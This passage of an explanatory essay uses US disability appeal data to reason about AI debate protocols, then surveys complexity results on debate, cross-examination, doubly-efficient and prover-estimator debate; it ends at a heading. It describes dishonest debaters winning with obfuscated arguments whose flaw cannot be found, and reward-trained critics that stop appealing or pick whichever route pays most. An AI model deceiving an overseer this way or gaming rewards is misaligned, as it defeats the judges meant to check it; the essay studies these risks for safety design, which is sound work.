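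The other 14 people in the sample did nothing further, and the auditors didn't establish why. They may have had weak claims and accepted the answer, in which case the extra level worked as intended. They may also have been ill and missed a 60-day deadline or couldn't face another round of forms. These 14 represent 86,400 people. If those people were as likely to win as the ones who went on, about 47,500 of them gave up benefits they would have received.

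The share of claims that judges allowed is a rough measure of how strong those claims were, and it was almost the same in both groups of states. According to the Inspector General's summary, the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies government procedure, found in 2013 that judges allowed 58% of the claims they decided in the ten states and 59% elsewhere. The Conference thought that reconsideration might not be filtering out enough cases to justify its cost. But the rates would also be similar if reconsideration removed some strong claims, by granting them, and some weak ones, by discouraging claimants from continuing.

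Out of every 100 people who went through reconsideration in 2015, about 12 won, 65 went on to a judge, 11 filed a new claim without appealing and 12 stopped. Suppose that without reconsideration all 100 would have gone to a judge and 58 would have won. With reconsideration, 12 of those 58 get their benefits early, and 38 (59%) of the 65 who go on to a judge win. The remaining 8 are among the 23 who filed a new claim or stopped, so about one in three of that group would have won. If we count dismissed cases as losses, the judges' success rates fall from 58% and 59% to 48% and 51%, and the same calculation gives about one in eight.

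This calculation is only illustrative. It combines data from different years and assumes that claimants in the two groups of states were alike. It also assumes that everyone who asked for reconsideration would otherwise have asked for a hearing. Still, both versions suggest that the people who dropped out had weaker claims than average, though some of them would have won. Reconsideration probably discouraged both people with weak claims and people who would have won.

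About three-quarters of disability claimants who lost at reconsideration appealed to a judge, whereas litigants appealed only about 15% of the American civil trials that ended in 2005, according to a federal survey. The survey is old, and the two groups face very different costs and stakes. Still, appeal rates can vary widely between systems, and a designer who borrows the rate from the civil courts could face several times as many requests for second hearings as expected.

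### Ten states without the level

Removing reconsideration sent more cases to judges. Morton quotes figures that Michael Astrue, then head of SSA, gave Congress in 2010. In 1998, before the test began, the share of first decisions that reached a hearing was 1.4 percentage points higher in the ten test states than elsewhere. By 2007 the gap was 7.5 points. Comparing the two gaps gives better evidence than a simple comparison between states because it accounts for the difference that already existed. It doesn't account for other changes during those nine years, such as in the local economy, and Astrue described Michigan as hard hit.

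Whether removal also improved decisions is less clear. In early 2002 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported promising results. The state offices in the test were granting more claims at the first decision, with about the same accuracy as other offices, and appeals reached a hearing office about 70 days sooner. The agency running the test had hoped for this, because it planned to spend the money saved on reconsideration on better first decisions. The test was in effect a practical trial of Schwartz's suggestion that better first hearings might be worth more than appeals.

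The trial changed several things at once, though, so we can't say how much of the improvement in the early results came from removing reconsideration. At the start, the ten states also offered claimants a conference with the examiner before a decision went against them. SSA dropped the conferences in 2002 because they delayed cases by two or three weeks. The ten states also let examiners decide most claims without a medical consultant's signature until October 2018, according to the Social Security Administration's *Modifications to the Disability Determination Procedures* (2018).

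The waiting times that the SSA Office of the Inspector General reported have similar problems. Among claimants who won before a judge in 2018, those in states with reconsideration had waited an average of 924 days since applying, and those in states without it had waited 845. People who won at reconsideration in 2015 had waited an average of 310 days. On these figures, the extra level shortens the wait by about a year and a half for people who win at it, and lengthens the wait by about eleven weeks for those who win later.

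The 79-day difference comes from a sample of 275 people, only 77 of them from states without reconsideration. SSA had not chosen the ten states at random, and waits varied greatly from place to place for other reasons. In the sample, winners in Massachusetts waited 630 days on average and winners in North Carolina waited 1,108, although both states had reconsideration. The comparison with 310 days uses cases from different years, and hearings became about 115 days slower between 2015 and 2018. All these averages leave out people who lost or gave up, so they don't measure how long a typical claimant waited for a final answer.

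After 19 years, SSA told the auditors that it had no information documenting the results of the test. At the request of two members of Congress, the Social Security Advisory Board (2020), an independent body that advises on the programme, tried to examine the decision to bring reconsideration back. It reported that a lack of data, or a decision not to share data, had hampered its work. The Board's *SSAB Annual Report FY 2020* says that SSA declined to provide data that it had. SSA had argued that restoring the level would make the process uniform across the country. The Board replied that a uniform appeals process does not address differences in how state offices operate and interpret the same policies.

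An AI developer could avoid most of these problems by assigning disputes at random to a protocol with or without the extra level, changing nothing else, and recording what happens to every dispute, including those the loser drops. It could also send some of the dropped disputes to an expert reviewer to find out how many of those losers were right.

### How the level pays for itself

SSA gave the auditors a financial argument for reconsideration. A hearing cost it about $3,600 and a reconsideration about $900, so the extra level covers its cost if it prevents one hearing for every four cases it handles.

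Reconsiderations for the same 100 people from 2015 cost $90,000. If all of them would otherwise have gone to a judge, the level prevented 35 hearings and saved $126,000 in hearing costs. Only 12 of those hearings were avoided because the claimant won, which saved $43,200. Adding the 11 people who filed a new claim brings the saving to $82,800, before subtracting the cost of handling those new claims. On these figures, the agency saves money on administration only if some people give up altogether.

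SSA also expected to spend less on benefits, projecting a net saving of $3.9 billion over ten years from restoring reconsideration in the ten states. The Congressional Budget Office, using different assumptions, expected a saving of about $1.2 billion, with spending falling by $1.5 billion for one disability programme and rising by $265 million for another. These savings come from people who receive benefits later or never, and the totals can't show whether their claims were valid. In January 2001 SSA had proposed removing reconsideration nationwide, along with other changes, on the grounds that the new process allowed more of the valid claims. It projected that the changes would add $41.5 billion to public spending over a decade, and a few months later it put the plan on hold because of the cost.

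Judging a debate protocol by how few disputes reach its most expensive reviewer can be misleading. That number falls when an early appeal settles disputes correctly, but also when honest critics stop objecting because the process wears them out, and the developer saves money either way. AI debaters don't get tired, but a training procedure that penalizes every appeal can teach them to stop appealing, whether or not they are right.

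### When the quick step becomes slow

When the Social Security Administration (SSA) decided to restore reconsideration, speed was a strong argument for it. In 2017, a reconsideration took 101 days and a hearing took 605, with more than a million people waiting for a hearing. By 2025, however, reconsiderations took 241 days on average and hearings took 285, according to the SSA's *FY27 Limitation on Administrative Expenses*. More people were waiting for a reconsideration (about 370,000) than for a hearing (about 281,000).

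Claimants who won at reconsideration in 2017 got an answer about 500 days sooner than if they had gone straight to a judge. In 2025 they got one about 44 days sooner. Most people lost at reconsideration and went on to a judge, and they had to wait an extra eight months. *New Bill Would Make Reconsideration Optional*, by the Empire Justice Center, a New York advocacy group, cites SSA data showing that claimants win 16% of the time at reconsideration and 50% of the time before a judge.

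Removing reconsideration would lengthen the queue for hearings, so these averages overstate what claimants would gain. In 2019 SSA estimated that without reconsideration in the ten states, the average wait for a hearing would be about two months longer for everyone by the end of 2021. Even if we add two months to the 2025 figure, people who now lose at reconsideration would still reach a judge's decision about six months sooner by skipping it.

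The balance could change again. The Social Security Administration's *Social Security performance* (2026) reports that hearings averaged 270 days in fiscal year 2026. The agency's budget request aims for 170 days for reconsiderations and 240 for hearings in 2027. If it met both targets, a claimant who won at reconsideration would wait 70 days less than one who went straight to a hearing. Whether a level is worth having can depend on the workload, so a developer should keep checking the queue at each level after setting up the protocol.

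Some members of Congress want to make reconsideration optional for claimants. On 23 April 2026 Representative Valerie Foushee of North Carolina introduced the *Respecting Every Claimant's appeal Options Now Act* (2026), known as the RECON Act or H.R. 8478. It would forbid SSA to require reconsideration before a hearing, starting with decisions made a year after the bill became law. Claimants could still ask for reconsideration. In mid-June the bill was still with the House Committee on Ways and Means, and the Empire Justice Center, which supports the idea, thought it might be unlikely to pass in the current Congress.

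The sponsor's case rests mainly on delay. *Rep. Foushee Introduces RECON Act to Cut Social Security Red Tape* (2026), a statement from the Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee, says that claimants who appeal now wait a median of 839 days for a final decision. That delay is serious on its own, but the statement adds that a denied claimant goes back into a process with 830,000 pending applications. That figure is close to SSA's count of people waiting for a first decision, whereas a denied claimant joins the queue for reconsideration, which is less than half as long.

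Claimants often know why they lost, and an optional level would let them use that knowledge to choose their next step. Neither the ten states nor the rest of the country gave them that choice. The Empire Justice Center suggests that reconsideration could still be worth choosing when new medical evidence is quickly available or when the first office made a clear error it can correct. If those people chose reconsideration and the others went straight to a judge, the success rate at reconsideration should rise well above 16%, and fewer people would go through a review that was unlikely to help them. Shavell wanted appeals to use the same inside knowledge, but here claimants would use it to choose the kind of hearing as well as whether to appeal.

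The code-review protocol could offer the same choice. A critic that lost because it hadn't tested the live version of the library could attach the test result and ask for a quick second look. A critic that thought the judge had misunderstood the evidence could go directly to the panel of three. The developer would have to set the reward deduction for each route carefully, because a critic trained on reward will take whichever route earns it more reward, and a small deduction for the second look could attract critics with nothing new to show.

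## How many rounds a debate needs in theory

Tribunal records show what a fresh judge adds to a dispute, but not how many exchanges or steps down to smaller questions to allow. Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by how much time or memory they take to solve, gives exact results on that number. Most of these results assume a judge who never errs on a question small enough to check.

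### What each extra statement adds

Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a program that runs in *polynomial time*, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, such as the square or cube. They work out which questions this judge can settle after debates of different lengths.

With no debate, the judge can settle a question like "Does this function crash on this input?" by running the function. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that a program can solve in polynomial time.

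A single statement from a critic can help a judge decide whether any input makes a function crash. If inputs are 100 bits long, there are 2^100 of them, too many to try. But if the critic names one that causes a crash, the judge can confirm it with a single run. NP is the class of problems in which a "yes" answer has a proof that is quick to check.

Two statements are enough to settle whether a function has settings under which it never crashes. The coder names the settings, the critic answers with an input, and the judge runs the function once. If such settings exist, the coder can name them and no input will cause a crash. Otherwise, the critic can find an input that causes a crash, whatever settings the coder names. A third statement lets the debate settle questions such as whether there are settings under which, whatever jobs customers submit, some schedule finishes them all on time.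 The coder names settings, the critic names jobs, the coder gives a schedule, and the judge checks whether every job finishes on time.

Each extra statement adds another "there is" or "for every" to the question and moves the debate up one level in the *polynomial hierarchy*. P is level zero, NP is level one, and a debate with *n* statements reaches level *n*. Longer debates can settle strictly more questions if all these levels differ, as is widely conjectured.

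If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can solve every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is whether the first player can force a win from a given Go position when the rules limit the number of moves. Two debaters can settle this by playing the game out.

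Halving explains the link between memory and the length of a debate. A program with 100 bits of memory has 2^100 possible states. If it runs for more steps than that, it must have returned to an earlier state and will loop forever. Any run that finishes therefore takes at most 2^100 steps, and 100 halvings reduce it to a single step. Lecture slides from the University of Washington outline the proof this way, with one player naming the state in the middle and the other choosing which half to challenge. Conversely, a computer can find the winner of any polynomial-length debate using only a polynomial amount of memory, by exploring the possible debates one at a time and remembering only the current one. The result predates AI debate, and *A Game-Theoretic Classification of Interactive Complexity Classes* (Feigenbaum, Koller and Shor, 1995) traces it to work on games that Chandra and colleagues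 published in 1981.

Irving and colleagues illustrate the power of debate with prime numbers. Suppose the coder states how many primes there are below 2^1000. It also gives the count for the lower half of the range, which fixes the count for the upper half. If the total is wrong, at least one half is wrong too. The critic picks a wrong half, and the coder splits it the same way. After 1,000 halvings, one number is left, and the judge tests whether it is prime. The judge only has to add, subtract and run that one test. But an honest coder would have to know the right count, and the fastest method that Irving and colleagues cite would take roughly 2^500 operations. The theorem allows for this by assuming that both debaters have unlimited computing power.

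### Why one path can stand for the whole tree

The theorem also assumes perfect play, meaning that a debater who has a winning move always finds it. Suppose a pull request changes ten functions and the coder claims that all ten work. If the claim is true, the coder can defend whichever function the critic challenges. If it's false, at least one function is faulty, and a perfect critic challenges a faulty one. A single challenge therefore shows whether all ten work. The same reasoning applies at every level below, so the debate only needs to follow one path.

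It is a very strong assumption that the critic always picks the half containing the error. Narrowing a million-step computation down to a single error takes about 20 halvings, and a critic that picks the wrong half even once will lose, because the dispute moves to a part where the coder is right. If its mistakes are independent, a critic that picks the right half 95% of the time will get through all 20 halvings only 36% of the time. At 99% accuracy it succeeds 82% of the time, and by guessing it succeeds about one time in a million.

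Irving and colleagues call their complexity results analogies because they don't expect practical machine learning to solve every problem in PSPACE. They hope that debaters close to perfect play will also be close to honest, but admit that this is "far from a solid argument".

### When the debate should end

The polynomial hierarchy shows what a given number of statements can settle, but a designer rarely knows in advance how many statements a question will need. Irving and colleagues give another example, in which Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali. The judge prefers Bali because it sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge's opinion changes with each statement, so under a fixed limit a debater may win just by speaking last.

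For this reason, they end the debate when one debater resigns because it no longer believes another statement would change the judge's mind, not when the judge feels sure. They also suggest asking judges for their opinion after each statement. If those opinions still swing back and forth near the end, the limit is too short or the debate isn't working.

Some questions need more rounds than any practical limit allows. Irving and colleagues would let a debater argue that a question is one of these, and would reward the debater if the argument succeeds. In a game with a limit of 100 moves, Alice can claim that the game will last longer and then play for delay. Bob refutes her if he wins within 100 moves. Otherwise, the judge records the question as unresolved, which is better than a wrong answer. The judge has to demand a real argument that the question can't be resolved, since debate would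 be useless if "nobody can know" always won.

### Exchanges, writing and reading

A longer debate can mean more exchanges, more writing by the debaters, or more reading for the judge. Designers can reduce one of these by increasing another.

For a computation of 2^20 (1,048,576) steps, repeated halving takes 20 exchanges, and the coder gives one midpoint state in each. If the coder instead gives 15 intermediate states at a time and the critic chooses among the 16 pieces, five exchanges are enough, because 16^5 = 2^20.

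| Pieces per exchange | Exchanges | Intermediate states the coder writes | Bits in the critic's choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 16 | 5 | 75 | 20 |
| 1,024 | 2 | 2,046 | 20 |
| 1,048,576 | 1 | 1,048,575 | 20 |

The critic's choices always add up to 20 bits, whether the critic makes five choices among 16 pieces, at 4 bits each, or two choices among 1,024 pieces, at 10 bits each. The judge can follow those bits to the disputed step and read only the states just before and after it. So the judge's work hardly changes, while the coder writes more than 50,000 times as much in the last row as in the first.

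Whether that is a good trade depends on the size of a state. If each state takes a megabyte, the coder writes about a terabyte in the single-exchange version and 75 megabytes in the five-exchange version. Going from 20 exchanges to five adds only 55 megabytes, so moderate branching removes most of the exchanges with little extra writing.

### One challenge and 23 bits

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines *debate query complexity* as the smallest number of bits a judge must read, from the question and the debate together, to be sure of a correct decision when the honest debater plays perfectly. The debate itself can be any length.

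Their main tool treats a computation as a circuit made of gates that each combine two bits into one by a simple rule such as "and" or "or". Suppose a circuit has 2^20 gates and the coder claims that its final output is 0. The coder writes down the output of every gate. The critic then either accepts this record or gives the number of one gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads 23 bits in total, 20 for the gate's number and three for its two inputs and the output that the coder wrote down for it.

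If the output really is 0, an honest coder writes down the true value of every gate, so the judge finds nothing wrong wherever the critic points. If the output is really 1, a record in which every gate followed from its inputs would be correct layer by layer, up to a final output of 1. The coder must therefore have either written 1 at the end, contradicting its own claim, or made a mistake at some gate. The critic points to whichever it is and wins. A circuit with *s* gates needs at most log *s* + 3 bits, where log *s* is the number of times one can halve *s* before reaching 1, so doubling the size of the circuit adds one bit.

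Some questions can be settled without writing out the full record. To check whether all of 1,048,576 tests passed, a circuit can combine the results in pairs, then combine those results in pairs, and so on for 20 layers. A critic that claims a test failed can start at the top and choose left or right at each layer until it reaches that test. The judge reads only 20 directions and one test result, and the debaters write very little. The number of bits depends on the number of layers, so this method is impractical for a chain of a million gates in which each needs the result of the one before. For such a chain, writing out the full record greatly reduces how much the judge has to read.

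Brown-Cohen and colleagues call the method of writing out a computation and challenging one point in it *cross-examination*, and they also apply it to the judge. The coder writes down, gate by gate, how the judge would have reached a verdict from the full debate, and the critic can dispute one gate. If the judge's procedure takes *m* gates, the judge reads only log *m* + 3 bits instead of the entire debate. Since a polynomial-time judge can decide every problem in PSPACE through debate, a number of bits proportional to log *n* is enough for all of them, where *n* is the length of the question. They also prove the converse, so the class of problems that can be decided with this many bits matches PSPACE exactly, provided that the judge may use polynomial-length advice that is fixed for each question length.

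The paper concludes that a question of a million bits needs around 20 queries, however complex the problem, but this is closer to the minimum than to a general figure. If the judge's procedure takes *n*^3 gates, a million-bit question needs 10^18 gates and the bound is 63 bits, which is still tiny compared with a million.

A judge who reads *ℓ* bits, choosing each place to look based on the bits already read, could reach fewer than 2^*ℓ* different places in total, depending on what those bits are. If the answer depends on every bit of a million-bit question, the judge must be able to reach all million places, and so must read at least 20 bits. If the judge may toss coins and err up to a third of the time, this minimum falls by at most three bits.

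The same count limits how many rounds can be useful. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that the debaters can skip any round in which the judge could never read either statement. An honest debater imagines a reply that its opponent might have given in the skipped round, works out its own move in private and carries on from there. At most 2^*ℓ* rounds are therefore useful, which is 32 for a judge who reads 5 bits and about 8 million for one who reads 23. Each side writes a single bit per round in this model, so the result limits how much they can usefully write and doesn't help in choosing between two rebuttals and three.

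Thirty years earlier, *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions* (Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues, 1995) had shown that a judge could read even less. The judge chooses at random which parts of the debate to read, and can decide any problem in PSPACE with a small chance of error by reading a fixed number of bits, however long the debate is. This doesn't contradict the minimum of about 20 bits, because the fixed number doesn't include the question, which the judge reads in full. The debaters must also write in a code that nobody could use to debate a pull request. It spreads every statement over a much longer text, so that a few random samples can expose a false one.

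Reading so little also makes the judge depend entirely on the critic. If the critic misses the faulty gate and points to a sound one, the judge accepts the false claim. An expert who read the whole trace might have noticed something odd. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how much more a judge must read when the debaters have limited computing power, and whether debates between real language models follow the logarithmic pattern.

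### Questioning the debaters separately

In an ordinary debate, each side hears everything the other says. In a *refereed game*, a judge exchanges private messages with two competing debaters. In 1997 Feige and Kilian proved that a single round of these games, with one question to each debater and one answer back, decides exactly the problems in PSPACE. An open debate takes a polynomial number of statements to decide the same problems. With polynomially many private rounds, the judge can decide everything in EXP, the class of problems that a computer can solve in exponential time. One such problem is determining who wins from a given chess position on a board of any size, with no limit on moves.

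Gutoski and Watrous (2004) noted in *Quantum Interactive Proofs with Competing Provers* that little was then known about numbers of rounds between these extremes. Games with a fixed number of rounds, such as two or ten, might have had the power of PSPACE, EXP, or something in between.

The shortening relies on the judge treating a long record as the values of a polynomial. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at very few points. Two of degree 10, for example, can agree on at most 10 of 1,009 points, so checking one point at random will tell them apart about 99% of the time. A debater that doesn't know which point the judge will check, or what the judge is asking its opponent, can't prepare a lie to fit.

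Kol and Raz (2014), in *Competing-Provers Protocols for Circuit Evaluation*, calculated how much communication each extra round saves. For a circuit with *s* gates in *d* layers, *r* rounds require *d*^(1/*r*) bits, multiplied by a fixed power of log *s*. If *d* is 2^20, *d*^(1/*r*) is about a million for one round, 1,024 for two, 16 for five and 2 for twenty, the same as the numbers of pieces per exchange in the table on narrowing. It makes sense to stop adding rounds once *d*^(1/*r*) is about as small as log *s*, because the power of log *s* is then the larger factor. For a chain of 2^20 gates, ignoring constants, this happens after about five rounds.

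In *Refereed delegation of computation*, Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2013) consider a customer with a weak computer who hires several servers to do a computation and wants the right answer as long as at least one server is honest. Their general method works for any efficient computation and takes a logarithmic number of rounds, so about 20 for a million steps. The servers use hashes to commit to the full state of a computer without sending it. A hash is a short fingerprint of a long record, made so that nobody can feasibly find two records with the same fingerprint. Canetti and his colleagues built a prototype for ordinary Windows programs, tested it on commercial cloud servers and found it efficient enough to use. They also proved that one round is enough for circuits with very few layers, such as one that adds a million numbers in pairs.

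A designer of AI debate can easily keep the debaters' messages private, but can't easily copy the one-round methods. Those methods rely on algebra that needs every step of the computation in an explicit mathematical form, and nobody has a formula for whether a human expert would accept a line of argument. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) points out that some of the most famous theorems about interactive proofs fail once the computation consults a "black box" such as human opinion. Narrowing and cross-examination still work because they only require the judge to check one step.

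### Writing the whole argument out

The same 2023 paper removes the need for debaters with unlimited computing power. In *doubly-efficient debate*, an honest debater does little more work than it would take to solve the problem once, and wins even against a dishonest opponent with unlimited computing power. The judge does far less work than either debater. The judge can also ask a human questions, and the aim is to keep the number of questions fixed however long the argument is.

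One protocol in the paper uses halving. The other avoids the recursion by having the coder write out its full chain of reasoning before the critic responds. The critic names one step and the earlier lines it relies on, and the judge reads only those. If the step calls for human judgement, a human answers one question about it. The motivating example is a long legal contract drafted by an AI, in which a misplaced comma can cost millions. A human reviewer would read only a few sentences, however long the contract was.

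Here cross-examination also means questioning separate copies of a debater that can't communicate. With a language model, a developer can create such a copy by calling the model again without the earlier messages. Suppose the critic disputes what a library call returned at step 700,000. The critic can ask a copy of the coder that hasn't seen the objection what the program did with that value at step 700,001, and the copy's answer must be consistent with the coder's. A coder that changes its story to escape a challenge risks contradicting its copy. The OpenAI team behind the physics debates introduced this method. If the debaters have unlimited computing power, it extends debate beyond PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems whose solutions may be exponentially long but can be checked in time proportional to some power of that length.

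Human judgement also varies from person to person, which makes the written-out argument harder to check. If each step depends partly on chance, a dishonest coder could choose a plausible outcome at every step and reach a conclusion that would almost never occur, without any single step being false. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore make the coder state a probability at each step, such as a 75% chance that a reviewer would call a study flawed. The coder and the critic then each supply a random number, and the two numbers together decide the outcome, so neither side can control it. If the critic thinks a stated probability is wrong, it stops the debate there, and the judge asks enough people to check that probability.

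This protection increases the number of rounds again, so a computation of 2^20 steps can take up to 2^20 rounds. The judge still examines only one step, but that step can require many human answers. The number depends on *K*, which measures how much the final result can change when the probabilities of individual judgements shift slightly. If *K* is 1, the constants in the paper call for about 20 million answers to the disputed question, because the judge must estimate a percentage to within about a sixth of a point. Brown-Cohen and colleagues chose those constants for the proof, and a developer could accept a rougher check with a weaker guarantee. Still, the number of answers can be far too large to pay for even if it doesn't grow with the length of the argument. In the worst case, *K* grows with the number of steps, and the human work grows with it.

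Even with all those answers, a single debate guarantees only that an honest coder with a true claim wins at least 60% of the time (completeness) and that a dishonest one with a false claim wins at most 40% of the time (soundness). Repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict improves both, and 101 independent repetitions would give the right result about 98% of the time.

The debaters must also predict human answers very accurately, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens if the human answers are wrong on some set of questions. Their method works only for arguments that a person could, with enough time and patience, have checked from beginning to end. This limit directly affects the number of rounds, because when an argument is too long for anyone to write out, the debaters have to go back to narrowing it step by step. A dishonest debater may then win with an obfuscated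 argument, whose flaw its opponent can't feasibly find.

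## Why deeper debates can fail, and what prevention costs

Computers can quickly tell whether a large number is prime, but nobody has published a fast way for ordinary computers to factor large numbers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this gap to show how a dishonest debater can win with an obfuscated argument.

Suppose a number is the product of two different, very large primes. Both debaters run the quick test and learn that the number isn't prime. The dishonest debater claims that it is prime, divides the possible factors up to the number's square root into 16 ranges, and claims for each range that it contains no factor. Exactly one of these 16 claims is false, because only the smaller prime is below the square root. The honest debater knows this but can't tell which claim to dispute. If it could reliably pick the right range, it could do the same with smaller and smaller ranges until it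 had factored the number.

Barnes and Christiano use a similar example to show how alike the two sides can look, though they don't expect this one to cause trouble in a real debate, and a judge could run the quick test too. The honest debater presents the test's result and a proof that the test works. The dishonest debater replies that the proof contains a mistake somewhere, but can't say where. The honest debater has to make the same reply about the 16 ranges. Every step the judge checks in the honest argument will be correct, but so will almost every step in the dishonest one.

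### Why more depth doesn't help

Halving a computation works in theory because the critic knows which half contains the error. A critic that has to guess among *q* subclaims at each level has a 1/*q*^*d* chance of picking the false one at all *d* levels. With 16 subclaims per level, it finds the false claim one time in 16 after one level, one in 256 after two and one in 4,096 after three. Adding levels makes the last claim easier for the judge to check, but if the critic is guessing, it also makes that claim more likely to be true, in which case the dishonest debater wins.

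The developer could repeat the debate and let the critic make a new guess each time. At depth three, exposing the lie once would take about 4,096 debates on average. There are 4,096 small claims at the bottom, so the judge could just check every claim instead.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes the same failure in a debate with only two levels. The coder writes out a calculation whose steps rest on things it has learned, and the critic picks one step for the coder to expand into reasoning a human can check. If one step is wrong and neither debater knows which, the critic needs the coder to expand all of them. One possible remedy, which works only for some problems, is for the critic to give the coder a related problem that the critic has built to have a known answer. With factoring, for example, the critic could multiply two primes of its own choosing and ask which range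 contains the smaller one. A coder that can't answer has little basis for its claims about the original number.

### The physics debates

Obfuscated arguments appeared in OpenAI's debates between people about physics puzzles. Barnes and Christiano reported in 2020 that the team had found rules to deal with several simpler tactics, such as evasive answers and ambiguous wording. The team then found that a dishonest debater could often make an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. As far as they could tell, this was possible for every physics question they were studying, including one about an iceberg and one about a ball on a string.

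The dishonest debater picks a related claim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if that answer is wrong. It asserts this claim, argues that its answer follows from it, and defends both points the same way. After many repetitions, it either is defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support almost anything.

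Barnes and Christiano give a version in formal logic. Suppose a debater wants to defend a false statement F. It picks a statement A that has a 50% chance of being true, and claims both "A" and "A implies F". If A is false, the first claim is false. If A is true, the second is false, because a true statement can't imply a false one. So exactly one of the claims is false, and nobody can tell which without knowing whether A is true. Splitting both claims the same way produces four, one of them false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. After ten levels there are 1,024 claims, and only one is false.

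They also drew up parts of two honest arguments for comparison. With less than half of each filled in, both already had about 30 claims, many of which could alone undermine the whole argument if wrong. To side with the honest debater on a claim at the bottom, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident, which they thought was probably too much to ask. This evidence comes from a small group's own examples. According to a reply under the post, the team had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws.

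Barnes and Christiano concluded that debaters with limited computing power can't be relied on to settle everything in PSPACE. They can settle problems in the class MA, roughly those whose answers have a proof short enough to write out and quick to check with the help of random choices. Doubly-efficient debate accepts a similar limit by making the coder write out its whole argument. For arguments too long to write out, Barnes and Christiano thought a judge could trust only those in which a random search would find any flaw that existed, either because the argument is small or because only many flaws would make its conclusion wrong.

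### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues build their protocol on arguments that can hold despite a few flaws. The coder becomes the *prover*, which splits claims into subclaims and chooses where the dispute goes next. The critic becomes the *estimator*, which only estimates how likely each claim is to be true and no longer has to find the flaw.

The prover first answers the question, and the estimator gives a probability that the answer is yes. The prover gets a small starting reward, which is larger on average the more the estimator agrees with it. Each round then goes as follows:

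1. The prover bets that the estimator's probability for the current claim is too low or too high, or says that it is about right.
2. The prover splits the claim into *q* subclaims.
3. The estimator gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. The protocol draws one combination at random according to those probabilities, and works out whether the current claim would then be true. It compares the result with the estimator's earlier probability and pays the prover if the bet was in the right direction.
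5. The prover picks one subclaim, and the dispute moves down to it.

At the deepest level of the debate, a human judges whether the last claim is true, and the protocol settles the final bet according to that verdict. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains in these bets.

Suppose the estimator gives a 70% chance that a pull request works, and the coder (the prover) bets that this is too low. On average, the coder gains 0.2 times the stake for that round if the estimator's probabilities for the subclaims imply a 90% chance, and loses 0.1 times the stake if they imply 60%. The coder therefore can't profit by always betting that the estimator is too pessimistic.

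This takes away the advantage of a hidden flaw. In the factoring example, the estimator can assume that exactly one of the 16 claims is false, with each equally likely to be the false one. It then gives each claim a 15/16 chance of being true, while still giving the number no chance of being prime. Suppose the prover picks a range and bets that 15/16 is too low, and the judge can check that range. The prover gains 1/16 of the stake 15 times out of 16 and loses 15/16 of it the other time, so on average it gains nothing. It can do better only if it knows something about where the factor is.

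In code review, the estimator might not be able to locate a bug, but it can often use the code's structure to identify the parts where bugs are likely. It can give low probabilities to claims about those parts until the coder provides enough tests to support them.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a suitable estimator exists for any prover and doesn't need vastly more computation. Their construction starts with equal probabilities for every combination. It then finds a way the prover could exploit the difference between those probabilities and the truth, adjusts the probabilities to remove that advantage, and repeats. The number of adjustments is limited, so the finished estimator is reasonably small. But nobody can run this construction, because each adjustment uses the true answers, so a developer still has to find a good estimator through training.

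### What stability means

An honest prover needs an argument that isn't too sensitive to an error in any one subclaim. If each subclaim has at most a probability *ε* of being changed from its correct answer, the main conclusion of a *ρ*-stable argument changes with probability at most *ρ* × *ε*, however the errors are correlated. Arguments with a lower *ρ* are more robust to these errors.

The paper's example is the claim that most studies support a drug's effectiveness. Suppose two-thirds of them do. To overturn the majority, a quarter of the supportive studies, or a sixth of all studies, would have to be wrong. If someone chose that quarter at random, each supportive study would have a 25% chance of being overturned, but the majority would certainly be overturned. An error of 25 percentage points in each subclaim can therefore cause an error of 100 points in the conclusion, so *ρ* is 4.

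*ρ* is higher when the majority is narrower. If 55% of a large number of studies support the drug, overturning one in 11 of the supporting studies is enough, and *ρ* is about 11. If all the studies support it, *ρ* is about 2.

This definition comes from the version of 23 July 2026, which corrects the main theorem. An earlier preprint defined stability using conditional probabilities, the chance that one subclaim is true given the answers to others. The corrected definition limits how much each subclaim's probability can change, without conditioning on the other answers. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, three of the paper's authors, found and fixed the error.

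### Why the stakes rise

A dishonest estimator could try to reject a true claim and hide its error by spreading it over many subclaims, so that any probability the judge saw would be only slightly wrong. The protocol counters this by multiplying the stake by *ρ* each round.

Suppose *ρ* is 4 and the dispute moves down twice before it reaches the judge. The coder's pull request works, but the estimator gives this a probability of zero. The coder always bets in the direction of the truth and picks the subclaim on which the estimator's error is largest. To stay consistent with its first answer, the estimator must be wrong by at least 25 percentage points on some subclaim, and then by at least 6.25 points on one at the next level.

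| Stage | Stake | Estimator's smallest consistent error | Coder's gain if the estimator now turns honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 1/16 | 100 points | 1/16 |
| Second round | 1/4 | 25 points | 1/16 |
| Human judgement | 1 | 6.25 points | 1/16 |

The stake grows as fast as the error can shrink, so waiting doesn't help the estimator. In the last row, the judge's answer has the same effect as the estimator turning honest. If the estimator had been honest from the beginning, the coder would have received only its starting reward of 1/64.

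The estimator can make the coder lose an early bet, but only by making a bigger mistake later. Suppose the estimator first gives the pull request a 90% chance, the coder bets that this is too low, and the estimator's next probabilities imply only 50%. The coder loses 0.4 × 1/16, or 0.025. But to imply 50%, the estimator must be off by at least 12.5 percentage points on a subclaim. If it then answers honestly in the second round, the coder gains 0.125 × 1/4, or about 0.031, which is more than it lost.

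### The price of each level

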